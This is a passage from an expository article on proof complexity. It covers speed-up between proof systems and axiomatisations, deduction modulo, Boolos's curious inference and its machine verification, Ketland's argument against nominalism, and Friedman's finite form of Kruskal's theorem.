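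The increase in proof length from eliminating cut has a computable bound, a tower of exponentials whose height is proportional to the greatest depth of the formulas in the original proof. Pudlak finds that the natural proof systems for first-order logic fall into two main classes, those with cut or an equivalent rule and those without. A system with cut can therefore have a tower-sized speed-up over one without it, even if both have the same axioms.

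### Different axioms for the same theorems

The choice of axioms can also matter, as with the two versions of Presburger arithmetic. Pakhomov and Daoud prove a similar result for the theory of real closed fields, which consists of all first-order truths about the real numbers with addition and multiplication. One axiom system, essentially Tarski's, states that every non-empty definable set of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The other states that every positive number has a square root and that every polynomial of odd degree has a root, with a separate axiom for each odd degree.

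The n-th sentence states that 2 has a y-th root for every whole number y from 2 to 2^(2^n). In the system with least-upper-bound axioms, the proofs grow polynomially in n. In the other system, a proof must use an axiom for polynomials of degree at least 2^(2^n − 1), and that axiom has at least as many symbols as the degree of those polynomials. Axioms for lower degrees aren't enough, because for any odd prime p, some field satisfies all the axioms for degrees below p but contains no p-th root of 2. The two systems prove the same theorems, so this double-exponential speed-up comes entirely from how the theory is axiomatised.

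Even axioms that only record calculations can change the number of steps a proof needs. To add m to a number in the usual notation, a direct proof in PA applies the equation x + S(y) = S(x + y) m times, but one step is enough if all true sums and products of numerals are axioms. Kreisel's conjecture fails with these axioms, and, as Buss remarked, so can the proposed lower bound on steps for Con^step_T(n). They also allow the same method to prove every sentence Con_PA(n) within a fixed number of steps. The numerals in those proofs are enormous, so the number of symbols is not similarly small.

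Gödel's own claim still holds after this change. In the argument with the idle quantifiers ∃x_1 … ∃x_n, only formulas that begin with a quantifier change. The new axioms contain no quantifiers, so they stay the same and the rest of the argument still works. Buss's 1994 paper also extends the theorem to the language of PRA, according to its abstract.

### Counting deduction but not computation

Gilles Dowek, Thérèse Hardin and Claude Kirchner developed deduction modulo to separate reasoning from calculation. It replaces some axioms with rewrite rules and treats formulas as interchangeable when the rules connect them. A proof contains only the deductive steps and the checker redoes the calculations, so proving 2 + 2 = 4 takes a single step.

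Burel's first example uses a rule that rewrites x × y = 0 as "x = 0 or y = 0". Suppose we have already proved t = 0 for some term t and want to prove t × t = 0. We can infer "t = 0 or t = 0" in one step, using the rule that lets us infer "A or B" from A. The rewrite rule makes this the same statement as t × t = 0.

With the corresponding equivalence as an axiom, ∀x∀y(x × y = 0 ↔ (x = 0 ∨ y = 0)), natural deduction takes five steps:

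| Step | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t = 0 ∨ t = 0 | from t = 0 |
| 2 | ∀y(t × y = 0 ↔ (t = 0 ∨ y = 0)) | the axiom, with t for x |
| 3 | t × t = 0 ↔ (t = 0 ∨ t = 0) | step 2, with t for y |
| 4 | (t = 0 ∨ t = 0) → t × t = 0 | one half of step 3 |
| 5 | t × t = 0 | modus ponens, from steps 1 and 4 |

This example saves four steps, but other rewrite rules can save arbitrarily many. Let Add(x, y, z) mean that x + y = z. One rule rewrites Add(0, y, y) as "true", and another rewrites Add(S(x), y, S(z)) as Add(x, y, z). Modulo these two rules, Add(i, i, 2i) has a one-step proof for every i. Burel proves that if any finite set of equivalent axioms replaces the rules, no fixed number of steps is enough to prove Add(i, i, 2i) for every i.

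Burel states in the proof that the second axiom must be used at least i times, but this is true only of cut-free proofs. With lemmas, one can first prove that adding 2 to both x and z preserves the relation, then 4, then 8, and so on, which takes a number of steps proportional to log i. The theorem still holds because the number of steps also grows without limit.

The difference in the number of symbols is modest. For i = 1,000, the one-step proof contains 4,000 copies of S. A direct proof from the axioms passes through 1,001 equations of this kind, which contain about three million copies of S in total. That total grows only like i².

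Rewrite rules can carry out any computation, so they could hide an entire proof search. Burel therefore requires the rules to be confluent, meaning different orders of rewriting can always be brought back to a common result, and limits the number of rewrites to at most a polynomial in the size of the starting expression. A program can then decide in polynomial time whether two formulas are interchangeable, as the Cook–Reckhow definition requires.

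The main theorem is about a short list of axioms that Burel calls FZ:

For every i, there is a finite system of rewrite rules that meets both conditions and for which any theorem with a k-step proof in Z_i has a proof from FZ, modulo the rules, of at most a constant times k steps.

FZ contains the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, two axioms for equality and a single induction axiom. Z_i has infinitely many axioms because induction and comprehension have an instance for each formula. Burel adapts Florent Kirchner's method, which gives each formula A(x) a code, which is a term of the language, and rules that turn "t satisfies the code" back into A(t). The single induction axiom covers all codes, so a proof can obtain induction for A by applying the axiom to A's code and rewriting the result with these rules. For comprehension, a function symbol turns each code into a set.

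For the formula "x = 0, or x belongs to some set", the decoding takes ten rewrites, none of which counts as a step. A comprehension axiom takes five steps to prove, however long its formula is. Because each instance of a scheme takes a fixed number of steps to prove, the whole proof grows by at most a constant factor.

The system is first-order in form, but it has terms for sets and rules that play the role of comprehension axioms. Writing those rules as axioms gives a conservative extension of Z_i, which for i ≥ 1 proves the consistency of Z_{i−1}, just as Z_i does. The system is therefore not evidence that PA can match higher-order arithmetic with better notation.

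Burel uses the system to divide the speed-up of Z_i over Z_{i−1} into two parts. Replacing the rewrite rules with finitely many axioms lengthens some proofs without limit, because they then need extra steps to decode formulas. But the version with axioms still has unbounded speed-up over Z_{i−1}, on the same sentences that Buss used. Burel concludes that computation accounts for some of the speed-up, but that its real source is the ability to reason about higher-order objects, even in a first-order encoding.

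Burel also turns the remaining axioms into rewrite rules, and the number of proof steps again grows only linearly. The resulting system has no axioms, but its rewriting may never end, because the rule for induction replaces a formula with a longer one that contains the original. Making induction a rule of inference instead allows proofs to be checked in polynomial time again.

Burel argues that leaving out rewrites does not merely hide part of the proof, because rewrites involve no choices, so they do not enlarge the search for a proof, and a checker can reconstruct them. That is a good reason to count them separately, but then the number of steps has no definite meaning until we specify which calculations we leave out of the count.

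### Symbol length under a change of notation

When length is measured in symbols, speed-up by every computable function does not depend on how a theory is formulated. Suppose that two formulations of a theory have the same theorems and that a program can check the proofs in each. Then the search that bounds the speed-up of a conservative extension also gives a computable bound on how much longer proofs can become when the formulation changes.

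Now suppose we reformulate both a theory T and a stronger theory S. Let g and h be computable functions such that an n-symbol proof in the new T translates into a proof of at most g(n) symbols in the old T, and an n-symbol proof in the old S translates into one of at most h(n) symbols in the new S. We can assume that g and h never decrease. If some computable, non-decreasing f limited the speed-up in the new formulations, any theorem of T with an n-symbol proof in the old S would have a proof of at most g(f(h(n))) symbols in the old T. This bound is also computable, so the old formulations would not have speed-up by every computable function either.

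The theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski on proper extensions therefore holds with or without the cut rule, with Craig's axioms, and in deduction modulo. It holds even for the system with strokes, whose checker is impractically slow. The argument doesn't work when proof length is measured in steps, because infinitely many proofs can have the same number of steps.

A conservative extension's speed-up over the original theory always has a computable bound, but the size of the speed-up can still depend on the proof system. GB still has a tower-sized speed-up over ZF if both theories switch from Hilbert-style proofs to sequent proofs with the cut rule, because the switch changes proof lengths only polynomially. If the cut rule were removed from GB alone, GB's proofs could grow by a tower of exponentials, which might cancel the speed-up.

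## Boolos's curious inference

The speed-ups described so far compare theories of numbers or sets. In *A curious inference* (1987), the American philosopher and logician George Boolos gave an example in pure logic, an inference from five premises to a conclusion. The shortest first-order derivation of the conclusion is too long for any physical device to write down, but a second-order derivation takes only a page or two.

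### The premises and the function

The language has a constant 1, a function symbol s with one argument, a function symbol f with two, and a predicate D. The premises are:

1. ∀n f(n, 1) = s1, which gives the value of f whenever its second argument is 1;
2. ∀x f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x), which covers the case where the first argument is 1;
3. ∀n∀x f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)), which applies when both arguments begin with s;
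4. D(1), so that D holds of at least one object;
5. ∀x(D(x) → D(sx)), by which D passes from any object x to sx.

The conclusion is D(f(ssss1, ssss1)).

None of these symbols has a fixed meaning, and the conclusion holds under every interpretation that makes the premises true. In the natural interpretation, the objects are the positive integers and s means "add 1". Then ssss1 is 5, and the conclusion is that D holds of f(5, 5).

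Under this interpretation, the first three premises determine every value of f. Premise 1 gives f(1, 1) = 2, and premise 2 adds 2 at each further step, so f(1, x) = 2x. Premise 3 defines each later row using the row before it. In the second row, f(2, x + 1) = f(1, f(2, x)), which is twice f(2, x), so f(2, x) = 2^x. In the third row, f(3, x + 1) is 2 to the power f(3, x), so f(3, x) is a stack of x twos. In the fourth row, each value after the first is a stack of twos whose height is the previous value.

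| n | f(n, 1) | f(n, 2) | f(n, 3) | f(n, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a stack of 65,536 twos |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | a stack of 65,536 twos | f(4, f(4, 4)) |

The function is a variant of one that Wilhelm Ackermann published in 1928, and it eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function. A stack of five twos already has 19,729 digits, and a stack of six is larger than a googolplex. The number f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536. (Ketland's 2005 article gives the height as 64,536, which is a misprint.)

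The conclusion concerns f(5, 5), which is much larger still. If we start with 2 and repeatedly replace the current number with a stack of that many twos, we reach f(5, 4) after f(4, 4) − 1 replacements and f(5, 5) after f(5, 4) − 1 replacements.

### The first-order derivation

The obvious derivation begins by using the first three premises to show that f(ssss1, ssss1) equals a numeral containing f(5, 5) − 1 copies of s. It then starts from D(1) and applies premise 5 repeatedly to obtain D(s1), D(ss1) and so on up to that numeral. Benzmüller and Kerber, in *A Lost Proof*, count f(5, 5) − 1 applications of modus ponens.

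Smaller versions of the inference show how suddenly this method becomes impossible. If ss1 replaces ssss1 in both places, the conclusion is about f(3, 3), which is 16, and fifteen applications are enough. With sss1, the conclusion is about f(4, 4), and nobody could write out the derivation.

Every other derivation that uses no lemmas is also long. By the same argument as for Pudlak's property I, a cut-free derivation has to apply premise 5 to each number below f(5, 5), because if it omitted a number m, we could interpret D as "at most m". It therefore needs at least f(5, 5) − 1 instances of premise 5.

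As Pudlak's example showed, lemmas can shorten proofs enormously even within first-order logic. Harvey Friedman estimates that a similar proof, for a stack of eight twos, takes about ten pages with lemmas and would not fit in the solar system without them.

Boolos's lower bound applies to derivations in M, a system from Benson Mates's textbook *Elementary Logic*, including those that use lemmas. In *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, Ketland (2022) quotes the result that every derivation of the conclusion in M has at least f(4, 4) symbols. Boolos called writing down such a derivation "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility".

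The bound is smaller than f(5, 5) because lemmas might shorten a derivation, but cut elimination shows that they cannot shorten it below f(4, 4) symbols. A derivation with L symbols contains no formula deeper than L, so removing its lemmas produces a derivation no longer than a stack of twos whose height is a fixed multiple of L. If L were less than f(4, 4), this stack would be smaller than f(4, 6), for any plausible value of the multiple. But a derivation without lemmas needs f(5, 5) − 1 instances of premise 5, and f(5, 5) equals f(4, f(5, 4)), where f(5, 4) is vastly greater than 6. So L is at least f(4, 4). The same reasoning would support a much larger bound.

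Later accounts often give only the cut-free result. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) credits Boolos with showing that cut-free derivations have a length comparable to f(5, 5). *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) repeats this and adds that lemmas would not help, because the lemma needed quantifies over properties, which first-order logic cannot express. That explains why the second-order proof has no direct first-order counterpart. It does not rule out a short derivation that uses other, first-order lemmas, but the lower bound for Mates's system does.

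### The second-order proof

In second-order logic, comprehension supplies a set for every condition the language can express. The proof below follows the main idea of Ketland's Isabelle article, which slightly simplifies Boolos's version. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and contains sx whenever it contains x.

1. **The set N.** Let N be the set of objects that belong to every inductive set (first use of comprehension). By this definition, every inductive set contains all of N. N is also inductive itself: 1 belongs to every inductive set, and if x belongs to all of them, so does sx. Applying this four times shows that ssss1 is in N.
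2. **The outer induction.** Let M be the set of all n such that f(n, x) is in N for every x in N (second use). The aim is to show that M is inductive. M then contains all of N, which means that applying f to two members of N always gives another member of N.
3. **M contains 1.** Let Q be the set of all x such that f(1, x) is in N (third use). Q contains 1, because f(1, 1) is s1 by premise 1. If Q contains x, then f(1, x) is in N, and so is ssf(1, x), which is f(1, sx) by premise 2. So Q contains sx. Q is therefore inductive and contains all of N, which is what M requires of 1.
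4. **If M contains n, it contains sn.** Let P be the set of all x such that f(sn, x) is in N (fourth use). P contains 1, again by premise 1. If P contains x, then f(sn, x) is in N. Since n is in M, f(n, f(sn, x)) is also in N, and by premise 3 this is f(sn, sx). So P contains sx. P is therefore inductive and contains all of N, so sn is in M.
5. **The conclusion.** M is inductive and ssss1 is in N, so f(ssss1, ssss1) is in N. By premises 4 and 5, the objects that have D form an inductive set, which contains all of N. Hence D(f(ssss1, ssss1)).

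The last step needs no comprehension, because second-order logic lets the predicate D replace a set variable directly. Boolos's version uses comprehension a fifth time, to define the subset of N whose members have D, and shows that f maps members of N into this subset.

The proof never calculates f(5, 5). It uses the number 5 only to show that ssss1 is in N, which takes one step for each s. A proof with a million in place of 5 would be longer only because of the extra steps for the numeral.

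The definition of N quantifies over all sets, including M, Q and P, even though the definitions of those three sets mention N. The proof depends on this, since N lies inside M only because the definition of N covers M. Benzmüller and Kerber explain why first-order definitions cannot replace this definition of N. If we defined N using M alone, the definitions of N and M would each need the other first.

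Π^1_1 comprehension is enough for the proof above. It allows sets to be defined by conditions that begin with "for every set" and otherwise quantify only over objects. The condition for N has this form, and once N exists, the conditions for M, Q and P refer to it but quantify only over objects. Heck (2022), in *Explosion and Cut Required*, a discussion on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, guessed that the natural formalisation uses Π^1_1 comprehension, but did not know of anyone who had checked.

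Comprehension for conditions without set quantifiers, as in ACA_0, would probably not be enough for a short proof. Adding such comprehension to a first-order theory typically shortens proofs by at most a stack of exponentials, as Solovay showed for GB over ZF. Like the change in length from removing lemmas, a change of this size makes little difference to a number as large as f(5, 5).

### One inference instead of infinitely many theorems

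Boolos's example is a single inference, whereas Gödel's claim concerns infinitely many theorems of arithmetic and compares theories that prove different things. The inference's premises include no theory of arithmetic, and they do not even imply that applying s ever gives a new object. They are all true, for example, in a domain with only one object, 1, where s1 = 1, f(1, 1) = 1 and D holds of 1. Benzmüller and colleagues note that s may run in a cycle and that 1 may be the successor of something.

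The premises also do not include induction. With induction for D, the derivation would take two steps: premises 4 and 5 would give ∀xD(x), and the conclusion is an instance of it. The second-order proof shows that induction works for the members of N and that f(ssss1, ssss1) is one of them. It cannot show that D holds of everything, because an interpretation may contain objects that cannot be reached from 1 by repeatedly applying s.

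By Gödel's completeness theorem, every valid first-order inference has a first-order derivation. Second-order logic therefore adds no new first-order inferences, and Boolos's example does not depend on incompleteness. Because second-order logic behaves like a conservative extension here, some computable function bounds how much it shortens derivations. No computable function bounds Gödel's speed-up between orders of arithmetic.

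That function must grow extremely fast. If we put the numeral for n in both places in the conclusion, the length of the second-order proofs grows only in proportion to n, while the length of the shortest first-order derivations eventually exceeds every primitive recursive function of n. Boolos chose n = 5, and the resulting inference can be stated in full in six lines. His lower bound for this case contains no unspecified constants, unlike the lower bounds for finite consistency statements.

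### Machine proofs

In 2001, Benzmüller and Kerber discussed the example as a challenge for automated theorem provers and thought that a solution was very far off. With unlimited time and memory, a complete higher-order prover would eventually find the enormous first-order derivation. But the short proof was missing from the part of the search space that such provers explored, which is why the paper is called "A Lost Proof".

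Most of these provers use Alonzo Church's type theory, in which the expression λx.φ(x) denotes the set of things that satisfy φ. The system can therefore prove any instance of comprehension it is given, so it does not include comprehension as an axiom. To find suitable sets during a search, the provers match expressions that contain set variables with other expressions, or try simple logical forms for those variables. Boolos's premises contain no set variables, so neither method can start.

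Checking a person's proof is much easier. In 2007, Benzmüller and Chad Brown verified Boolos's argument in the proof assistants Omega and Mizar, in about as much detail as Boolos gave. Ketland did the same in June 2022 in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. One of his two versions follows Boolos closely and has eighteen lemmas. The other has fourteen and, like the proof above, doesn't use D until the end. Isabelle's automatic methods verified each lemma quickly, but Ketland had to choose the definitions and lemmas himself.

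Later in 2022, Benzmüller and colleagues reported that provers could find the lemmas on their own once they had the right definitions. The researchers defined "inductive" as above and a relation p(x, y), which holds when f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set. Each prover had 300 seconds. The table lists the successful runs.

| Help given | Prover | Time in seconds | Inferences in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
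| two definitions | E | 13.8 | 45 |
| two definitions | Zipperposition | 85.7 | 29 |
| two definitions | Leo-III | 231.0 | 445 |
| the two definitions, written as instances of comprehension | Leo-III | 215.8 | 409 |
| one combined definition | E | 0.3 | 47 |
| one combined definition, written as an instance of comprehension | E | 0.2 | 53 |

The provers use different rules, so their inference counts are not comparable. The combined definition replaces "inductive" in the definition of p with its meaning. Using it reduced E's time from nearly 14 seconds to a fraction of a second.

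E's proof also differs from Boolos's. Let p_x be the set of all y such that f(x, y) is in N. E proved that p_1 is inductive and that if p_x is inductive, so is p_{sx}. These lemmas correspond to the third and fourth steps of the proof above. Boolos then uses an outer induction to cover every x in N, whereas E applied its second lemma four times to get from p_1 to p_5, so it did not need the set M. E worked backwards, assuming that the conclusion was false and deriving a contradiction. This approach is simpler than a second induction for the number 5, but it would take 999,999 applications of the lemma for a million.

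*Automation of Boolos’ Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same group repeated the experiment in Isabelle. They used Sledgehammer, a tool that passes a problem to several external provers and has Isabelle check what they return. Sledgehammer ran out of time without the definitions, but when it was given either one or two of them, several provers succeeded on an ordinary 2019 laptop.

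In October 2026, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto reported that a person still has to supply one definition. Provers search in cut-free calculi to keep the number of options manageable, and they generally do not introduce new instances of comprehension. As a remedy, the 2022 paper proposed that when a problem contains equations that define a function step by step, as premises 1 to 3 do, the prover could automatically define the smallest inductive set and a relation like p for that function. This would cover Boolos's example and others like it, but it is not a general way of inventing concepts.

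This limit applies to traditional provers. Language models that write formal proofs routinely introduce lemmas, although they make less use of them than people do. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean. Intermediate claims made 40% of the AI-written proofs larger, compared with 13% of those in mathlib. Aryal also measured how much shorter each proof could become if every repeated piece were proved once and reused. The AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction, and those in mathlib achieved 73%. Boolos's definitions have been in print since 1987, so producing them today would not show that a model could have invented them.

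### What the example shows about human reasoning

People readily see that the inference is valid, but nobody can have gone through a first-order derivation of it. Boolos concluded from this that no standard first-order system is "a satisfactory idealization of the psychological mechanisms or processes" by which people recognise logical consequences, even first-order ones (quoted in Ketland 2005).

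This is a strong argument against the view that people recognise a first-order consequence by carrying out something like a first-order derivation from the premises alone. It is weaker evidence about what they do instead. Someone who looks at the premises will probably think of s as "the next number", take f(5, 5) to be a number reachable by counting, and notice that if D holds of a number, it holds of the next. That reasoning relies on knowledge about numbers that the premises do not contain. Benzmüller and Kerber suspect that a person who had never encountered the principle of induction would have almost no chance of finding the trick. If so, mathematical training explains a good deal of why people accept the inference so easily.

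Heck reads Boolos as making the stronger claim that a proper formalisation of ordinary mathematical reasoning has to be second-order. Heck compares this with Boolos's 1984 article "Don't Eliminate Cut", which contrasts two ways of doing first-order logic: natural deduction, which allows lemmas, and the method of trees, which does not. Boolos held there that "sustained ordinary reasoning" is impossible without appeal to conclusions already established. Heck suggests that anyone who accepts shorter proofs as a reason to prefer a logic with lemmas has a similar reason to prefer second-order logic.

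In *Explosion and Cut Required*, Friedman (2022) rejected the extension. He argued that the problem disappears if we treat the inference as mathematics instead of pure logic. He was unconvinced by Boolos's assumption that the inference belongs to logic because its premises use only the most basic vocabulary and its conclusion follows from them. We can always replace second-order notions with first-order logic plus mathematical notions and axioms for them. For Friedman, first-order logic is special because it remains when everything reducible has been reduced.

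Friedman is right about length. We can add a second kind of variable, for sets, and a symbol for membership to the first-order language. We can then write the four instances of comprehension as ordinary axioms about sets, and add a fifth stating that the objects that have D form a set, because the predicate D can no longer replace a set variable. Every line of the proof carries over as a first-order step, and the proof stays practically the same length. First-order set theory can also give a short proof, using its own axioms. So the proof is short because of the axioms about sets, whether or not we count them as part of logic. Burel's first-order systems for higher-order arithmetic support this conclusion, since they keep the short proofs by encoding the higher-order objects.

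The first-order version, however, has ten premises instead of five. To conclude that D(f(ssss1, ssss1)) follows from Boolos's five alone, one has to know that the five axioms about sets never rule out an interpretation of the original premises. They never do, because one can add all sets of the objects in any such interpretation without changing the objects themselves. But this is further reasoning about sets, which a reasoner confined to the original vocabulary cannot carry out.

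Heck replied to Friedman that the argument was never meant to settle whether second-order logic is really logic. According to Heck, Boolos said near the end of his life that he no longer understood that question when people put it so baldly. If the set axioms are mathematics, Heck argued, Boolos's example shows that quite ordinary thinking already involves mathematics. Heck prefers Frege's conception, on which logic consists of the principles that apply to every subject matter, and thinks examples like Boolos's can be modified so that they don't seem specifically mathematical. Whether the reasoning that convinces people counts as logic or as mathematics, it goes beyond first-order derivation from the five premises, which is all the psychological argument requires.

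### Ketland's argument against nominalism

Nominalists deny that numbers, sets and functions exist. A well-known objection, associated with W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam, is that science needs mathematics, so anyone who accepts science should accept mathematical objects too. Ketland's 2005 article bases a new version of this objection on the length of proofs. Nominalists presumably agree that Boolos's inference is valid. But a direct derivation is too long for them to check, and the short proof assumes that sets exist. Ketland argues that they therefore have no acceptable reason for believing it valid.

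Since Boolos's example depends on an exotic function, Ketland adds more familiar examples. In the first, there are 100 people in a room, and each lives in exactly one of the 99 houses in a street, so at least two people share a house. Set theory proves this in a few lines with the pigeonhole principle: if a set X has more members than a set Y, every function from X to Y maps two members of X to the same member of Y.

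First-order logic can express the premises without mentioning numbers. "There are at most three Fs", for example, becomes

∃x_1∃x_2∃x_3∀y(F(y) → (y = x_1 ∨ y = x_2 ∨ y = x_3)).

"There are at least four Fs" is the negation of "There are at most three Fs", and "There are exactly n Fs" combines an "at least" sentence with an "at most" sentence. If the variables have binary subscripts, the length of such sentences grows in proportion to n log n. Ketland calculates that "There are at least one million books in Cambridge University library" would take about ten million symbols, which would stretch 10 kilometres at a thousand symbols per metre.

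Ketland estimates, without proof, that the shortest derivation for the people and houses probably has more than 10^8 symbols. Buss proved in 1987 that propositional versions of the pigeonhole principle have proofs of polynomial length. The estimated upper bound is n^20, or 10^40 for n = 100. Ketland also reports that the automated prover SPASS took 21 minutes on a desktop computer to prove the propositional version for n = 7, but this time reflects how hard the proof was to find rather than how long it has to be.

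In the second example, every UK citizen has exactly one national insurance number, no two citizens share one, and every number belongs to a citizen. So if there are 60 million citizens, there are 60 million numbers. By the n log n formula, just stating without numerals that there are 60 million citizens would take over a billion symbols. Ketland points out that people without mathematical training find such inferences obvious. They readily see that if there are 20 people and only 15 handouts, some people will have to share.

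A derivation of the estimated 10^8 symbols would take up about 100 megabytes, which a computer can easily store and check. If one exists, a nominalist could have a machine verify it and rely on the result, as people rely on other long calculations. No machine could check a derivation of f(4, 4) symbols. Boolos's inference therefore supports Ketland's case better than the everyday inferences do, although its validity is less obvious to people without training.

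Hartry Field, the best-known defender of nominalism about mathematics, treats mathematics as a useful shortcut. He holds that it is conservative, meaning that any conclusion about physical things that we reach with its help already follows from our premises about physical things. Ketland doubts this, and adds that even if it were true, proofs without mathematics would be practically impossible and not merely "long-winded". The second point does not refute Field by itself, since he needs these direct proofs to exist but not to be usable. But a nominalist who relies on the shortcut needs a reason to believe that mathematics is conservative, and the usual proofs of that are themselves mathematical.

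Heck thinks Ketland's examples do look mathematical, which gives the argument some force, but mentions a reply. We can treat "there are just as many Fs as Gs" as a quantifier with its own rules, instead of building numerical statements from first-order quantifiers. The inference about national insurance numbers then becomes short without reference to numbers as objects. Aldo Antonelli argued that such quantifiers are in a sense first-order, and Heck has argued something similar.

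Boolos's own work suggests a comparable reply for the curious inference. In another 1984 article, he proposed reading second-order quantifiers as plurals, so that "there is a set of exactly the Fs" becomes "there are some things that are exactly the Fs". The proof needs only nonempty sets of individual objects, so this reading covers every use of comprehension. A nominalist who accepts that plural talk does not commit speakers to sets can therefore accept the short proof. Critics of the plural reading doubt that it avoids sets, so Ketland's argument still has force for them.

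## Theorems of ordinary mathematics with very long proofs in weak systems

Logicians constructed most of the example sentences so far to have long proofs. Some theorems about trees and colourings are closer to ordinary mathematics. They do not mention proofs or theories, and each is a finite version of a theorem that mathematicians had proved for other reasons. But logicians chose these finite versions because weak theories cannot prove them.

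### Unprovable theorems with provable instances

The theorems have the form "for every n there is an m such that A(n, m)", where a program can check A(n, m) for any two numbers. If such a theorem is true but T does not prove it, T still proves each instance by calculation, as with finite consistency statements. The calculation has to check a suitable m, so this proof is enormous if the smallest suitable m is enormous. A stronger theory that proves the general theorem can prove each instance by substituting a numeral for n.

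T might also have a shorter proof that avoids the calculation, even if T cannot prove the general theorem. For example, PA cannot prove that for every n there is an m such that m = n and n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. But each instance has a short proof that checks a single text. Instances need long proofs when m grows so fast that no short proof in T could establish that m exists.

### Friedman's finite form of Kruskal's theorem

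A finite rooted tree has one vertex at the top, the root, and each vertex has any number of children below it. One tree embeds in another if we can match each of its vertices with a different vertex of the other tree so that lowest common ancestors also match. For example, a root with three children does not embed in a root with two children, one of which has two children of its own. The second tree has three vertices without children, but two of them have a common ancestor below the root.

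Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960 that in every infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree embeds in a later one. According to Gallier (1991), in *What's So Special About Kruskal's Theorem and the Ordinal Γ0?*, computer scientists use the theorem to show that certain systems of rewrite rules always terminate. Harvey Friedman's finite form, which Friedman (2006), in *a very exciting claim 1*, restates, limits the size of the trees:

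For every k there is an n such that, in any sequence of n trees whose i-th tree has at most i + k vertices, some tree embeds in a later one.

For k = 2, the longest sequence without an embedding has five trees: a chain of three vertices, then a root with three children, a root with two, a root with one, and a single vertex. Any sixth tree would contain a copy of the single vertex.

For k = 3, Friedman (2006), in *Integer Thresholds in FFF*, guessed that the longest sequence has well under 100 trees. Giroux (2026), in *A Lower Bound for Kruskal's Weak Tree Function*, constructed one with 844,424,930,131,960 trees. Much of it consists of trees with two long legs. Whenever one leg loses a vertex, the other can grow until the tree reaches the current size limit, and then shrink one vertex at a time. Each round takes about twice as many trees as the one before. Two legs of length 4 last for 82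 steps, and two of length 46 for over 422 trillion.

The table combines these values with the proof lengths that Friedman announced without proof in 2006. A is a one-argument version of Ackermann's function, similar to Boolos's f(n, n). ACA is ACA_0 with induction for all formulas of its language, and ATR is a much stronger fragment of second-order arithmetic.

| Limit on the i-th tree | Longest sequence without an embedding | Symbols needed to prove that a longest one exists |
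|---|---|---|
| i + 1 | 2 | few |
| i + 2 | 5 | few |
| i + 3 | at least 844,424,930,131,960 | no figure, but very elementary methods are enough |
| i + 4 | far larger | at least A(10) in PA, at most 10,000 in ACA |
| i + 5 | larger still | at least A(10) in ATR |

Adding one vertex to each tree thus turns a statement provable by elementary methods into one with no feasible proof in PA, and adding a second leaves it with no feasible proof in ATR. The extra induction in ACA matters because the speed-up of ACA_0 over PA is too small to make much difference to A(10).

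### The short proof

The short proof in a stronger system starts by proving Kruskal's theorem. A sequence of trees is bad if no tree in it embeds in a later one. If infinite bad sequences exist, we can choose T_1 as small as possible among the trees that begin such a sequence, then T_2 as small as possible among the trees that can follow T_1 in such a sequence, and so on. Removing the roots leaves smaller trees, which cannot form an infinite bad sequence, because that sequence would have allowed a smaller choice at some stage. A theorem of Graham Higman's about finite lists then shows that some T_i embeds in a later T_j, which is a contradiction. This proof is due to Crispin Nash-Williams, and Gallier's version of it takes about a page.

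The finite form follows from Kruskal's theorem by contradiction. If it failed for some k, there would be bad sequences of every finite length that respect the size limit. Only finitely many have any given length, and every initial part of a bad sequence is bad, so these sequences form an infinite tree in which each vertex has finitely many children. By Kőnig's lemma, such a tree has an infinite path. This path gives an infinite bad sequence, which contradicts Kruskal's theorem.

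Each choice of a smallest tree refers to all infinite sequences of trees. Unlike PA, Z_1 can express this, so it can formalise the whole argument and substitute 10, or any other number, for k. *Unprovability in Mathematics* (Freund, 2021) shows that even for binary trees, Kruskal's theorem has no proof in conservative extensions of PA such as ACA_0.

### Where the stack of 1,000 twos comes from

The best-known version of the example allows i + 10 vertices and puts the length of the shortest proof in PA at no less than a stack of 1,000 twos. These two numbers seem to come from different results. Friedman (1998), in *Predicatively Unfeasible Integers*, recalls claiming that n is gigantic even for k = 11, but says that no specific result appeared in print. The stack of twos is in a 1985 article by Rick Smith, which presents one of Friedman's arguments about trees with labels:

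There is a number n such that, in any sequence of n trees with vertices labeled from 1 to 6, where the i-th tree has at most i vertices, some tree embeds in a later one with its labels preserved.

A finite search can prove this sentence. But Friedman (2006), in *Clarification of Smith Article*, states that any proof in ACA_0 + Π^1_2-BI has at least as many symbols as a stack of 1,000 twos. This theory adds to ACA_0 a strong form of induction along infinite orderings. It contains PA, so the bound holds for PA too. (The 1998 message gives the height of the stack as 100, but Friedman's later messages give 1,000.)

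The proof turns a short derivation into a long sequence of trees:

1. Let x be the code number of a proof of the sentence. From x, one can calculate a descending sequence of p ordinals, which are numbers that continue past the finite ones. By the analysis of this theory, p is at least as large as the smallest n that makes the sentence true.
2. One can write these ordinals as p trees with labels 1 and 2, none of which embeds in a later one. The i-th has at most 2^(1000x) + i vertices, which is too many for the limit in the sentence.
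3. To make room, put other trees in front. With six labels, one can construct a stack of 1,008 twos of them, within the size limit and with no embeddings. Each has a label that the trees from step 2 lack, so it does not embed in any of those either.
4. If x is no larger than a stack of 1,006 twos, the trees from step 2 now come late enough to respect the limit. The combined sequence has more than p trees and no embedding, which contradicts step 1.

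So x is larger than a stack of 1,006 twos, and the proof has at least a stack of 1,000 twos of symbols.

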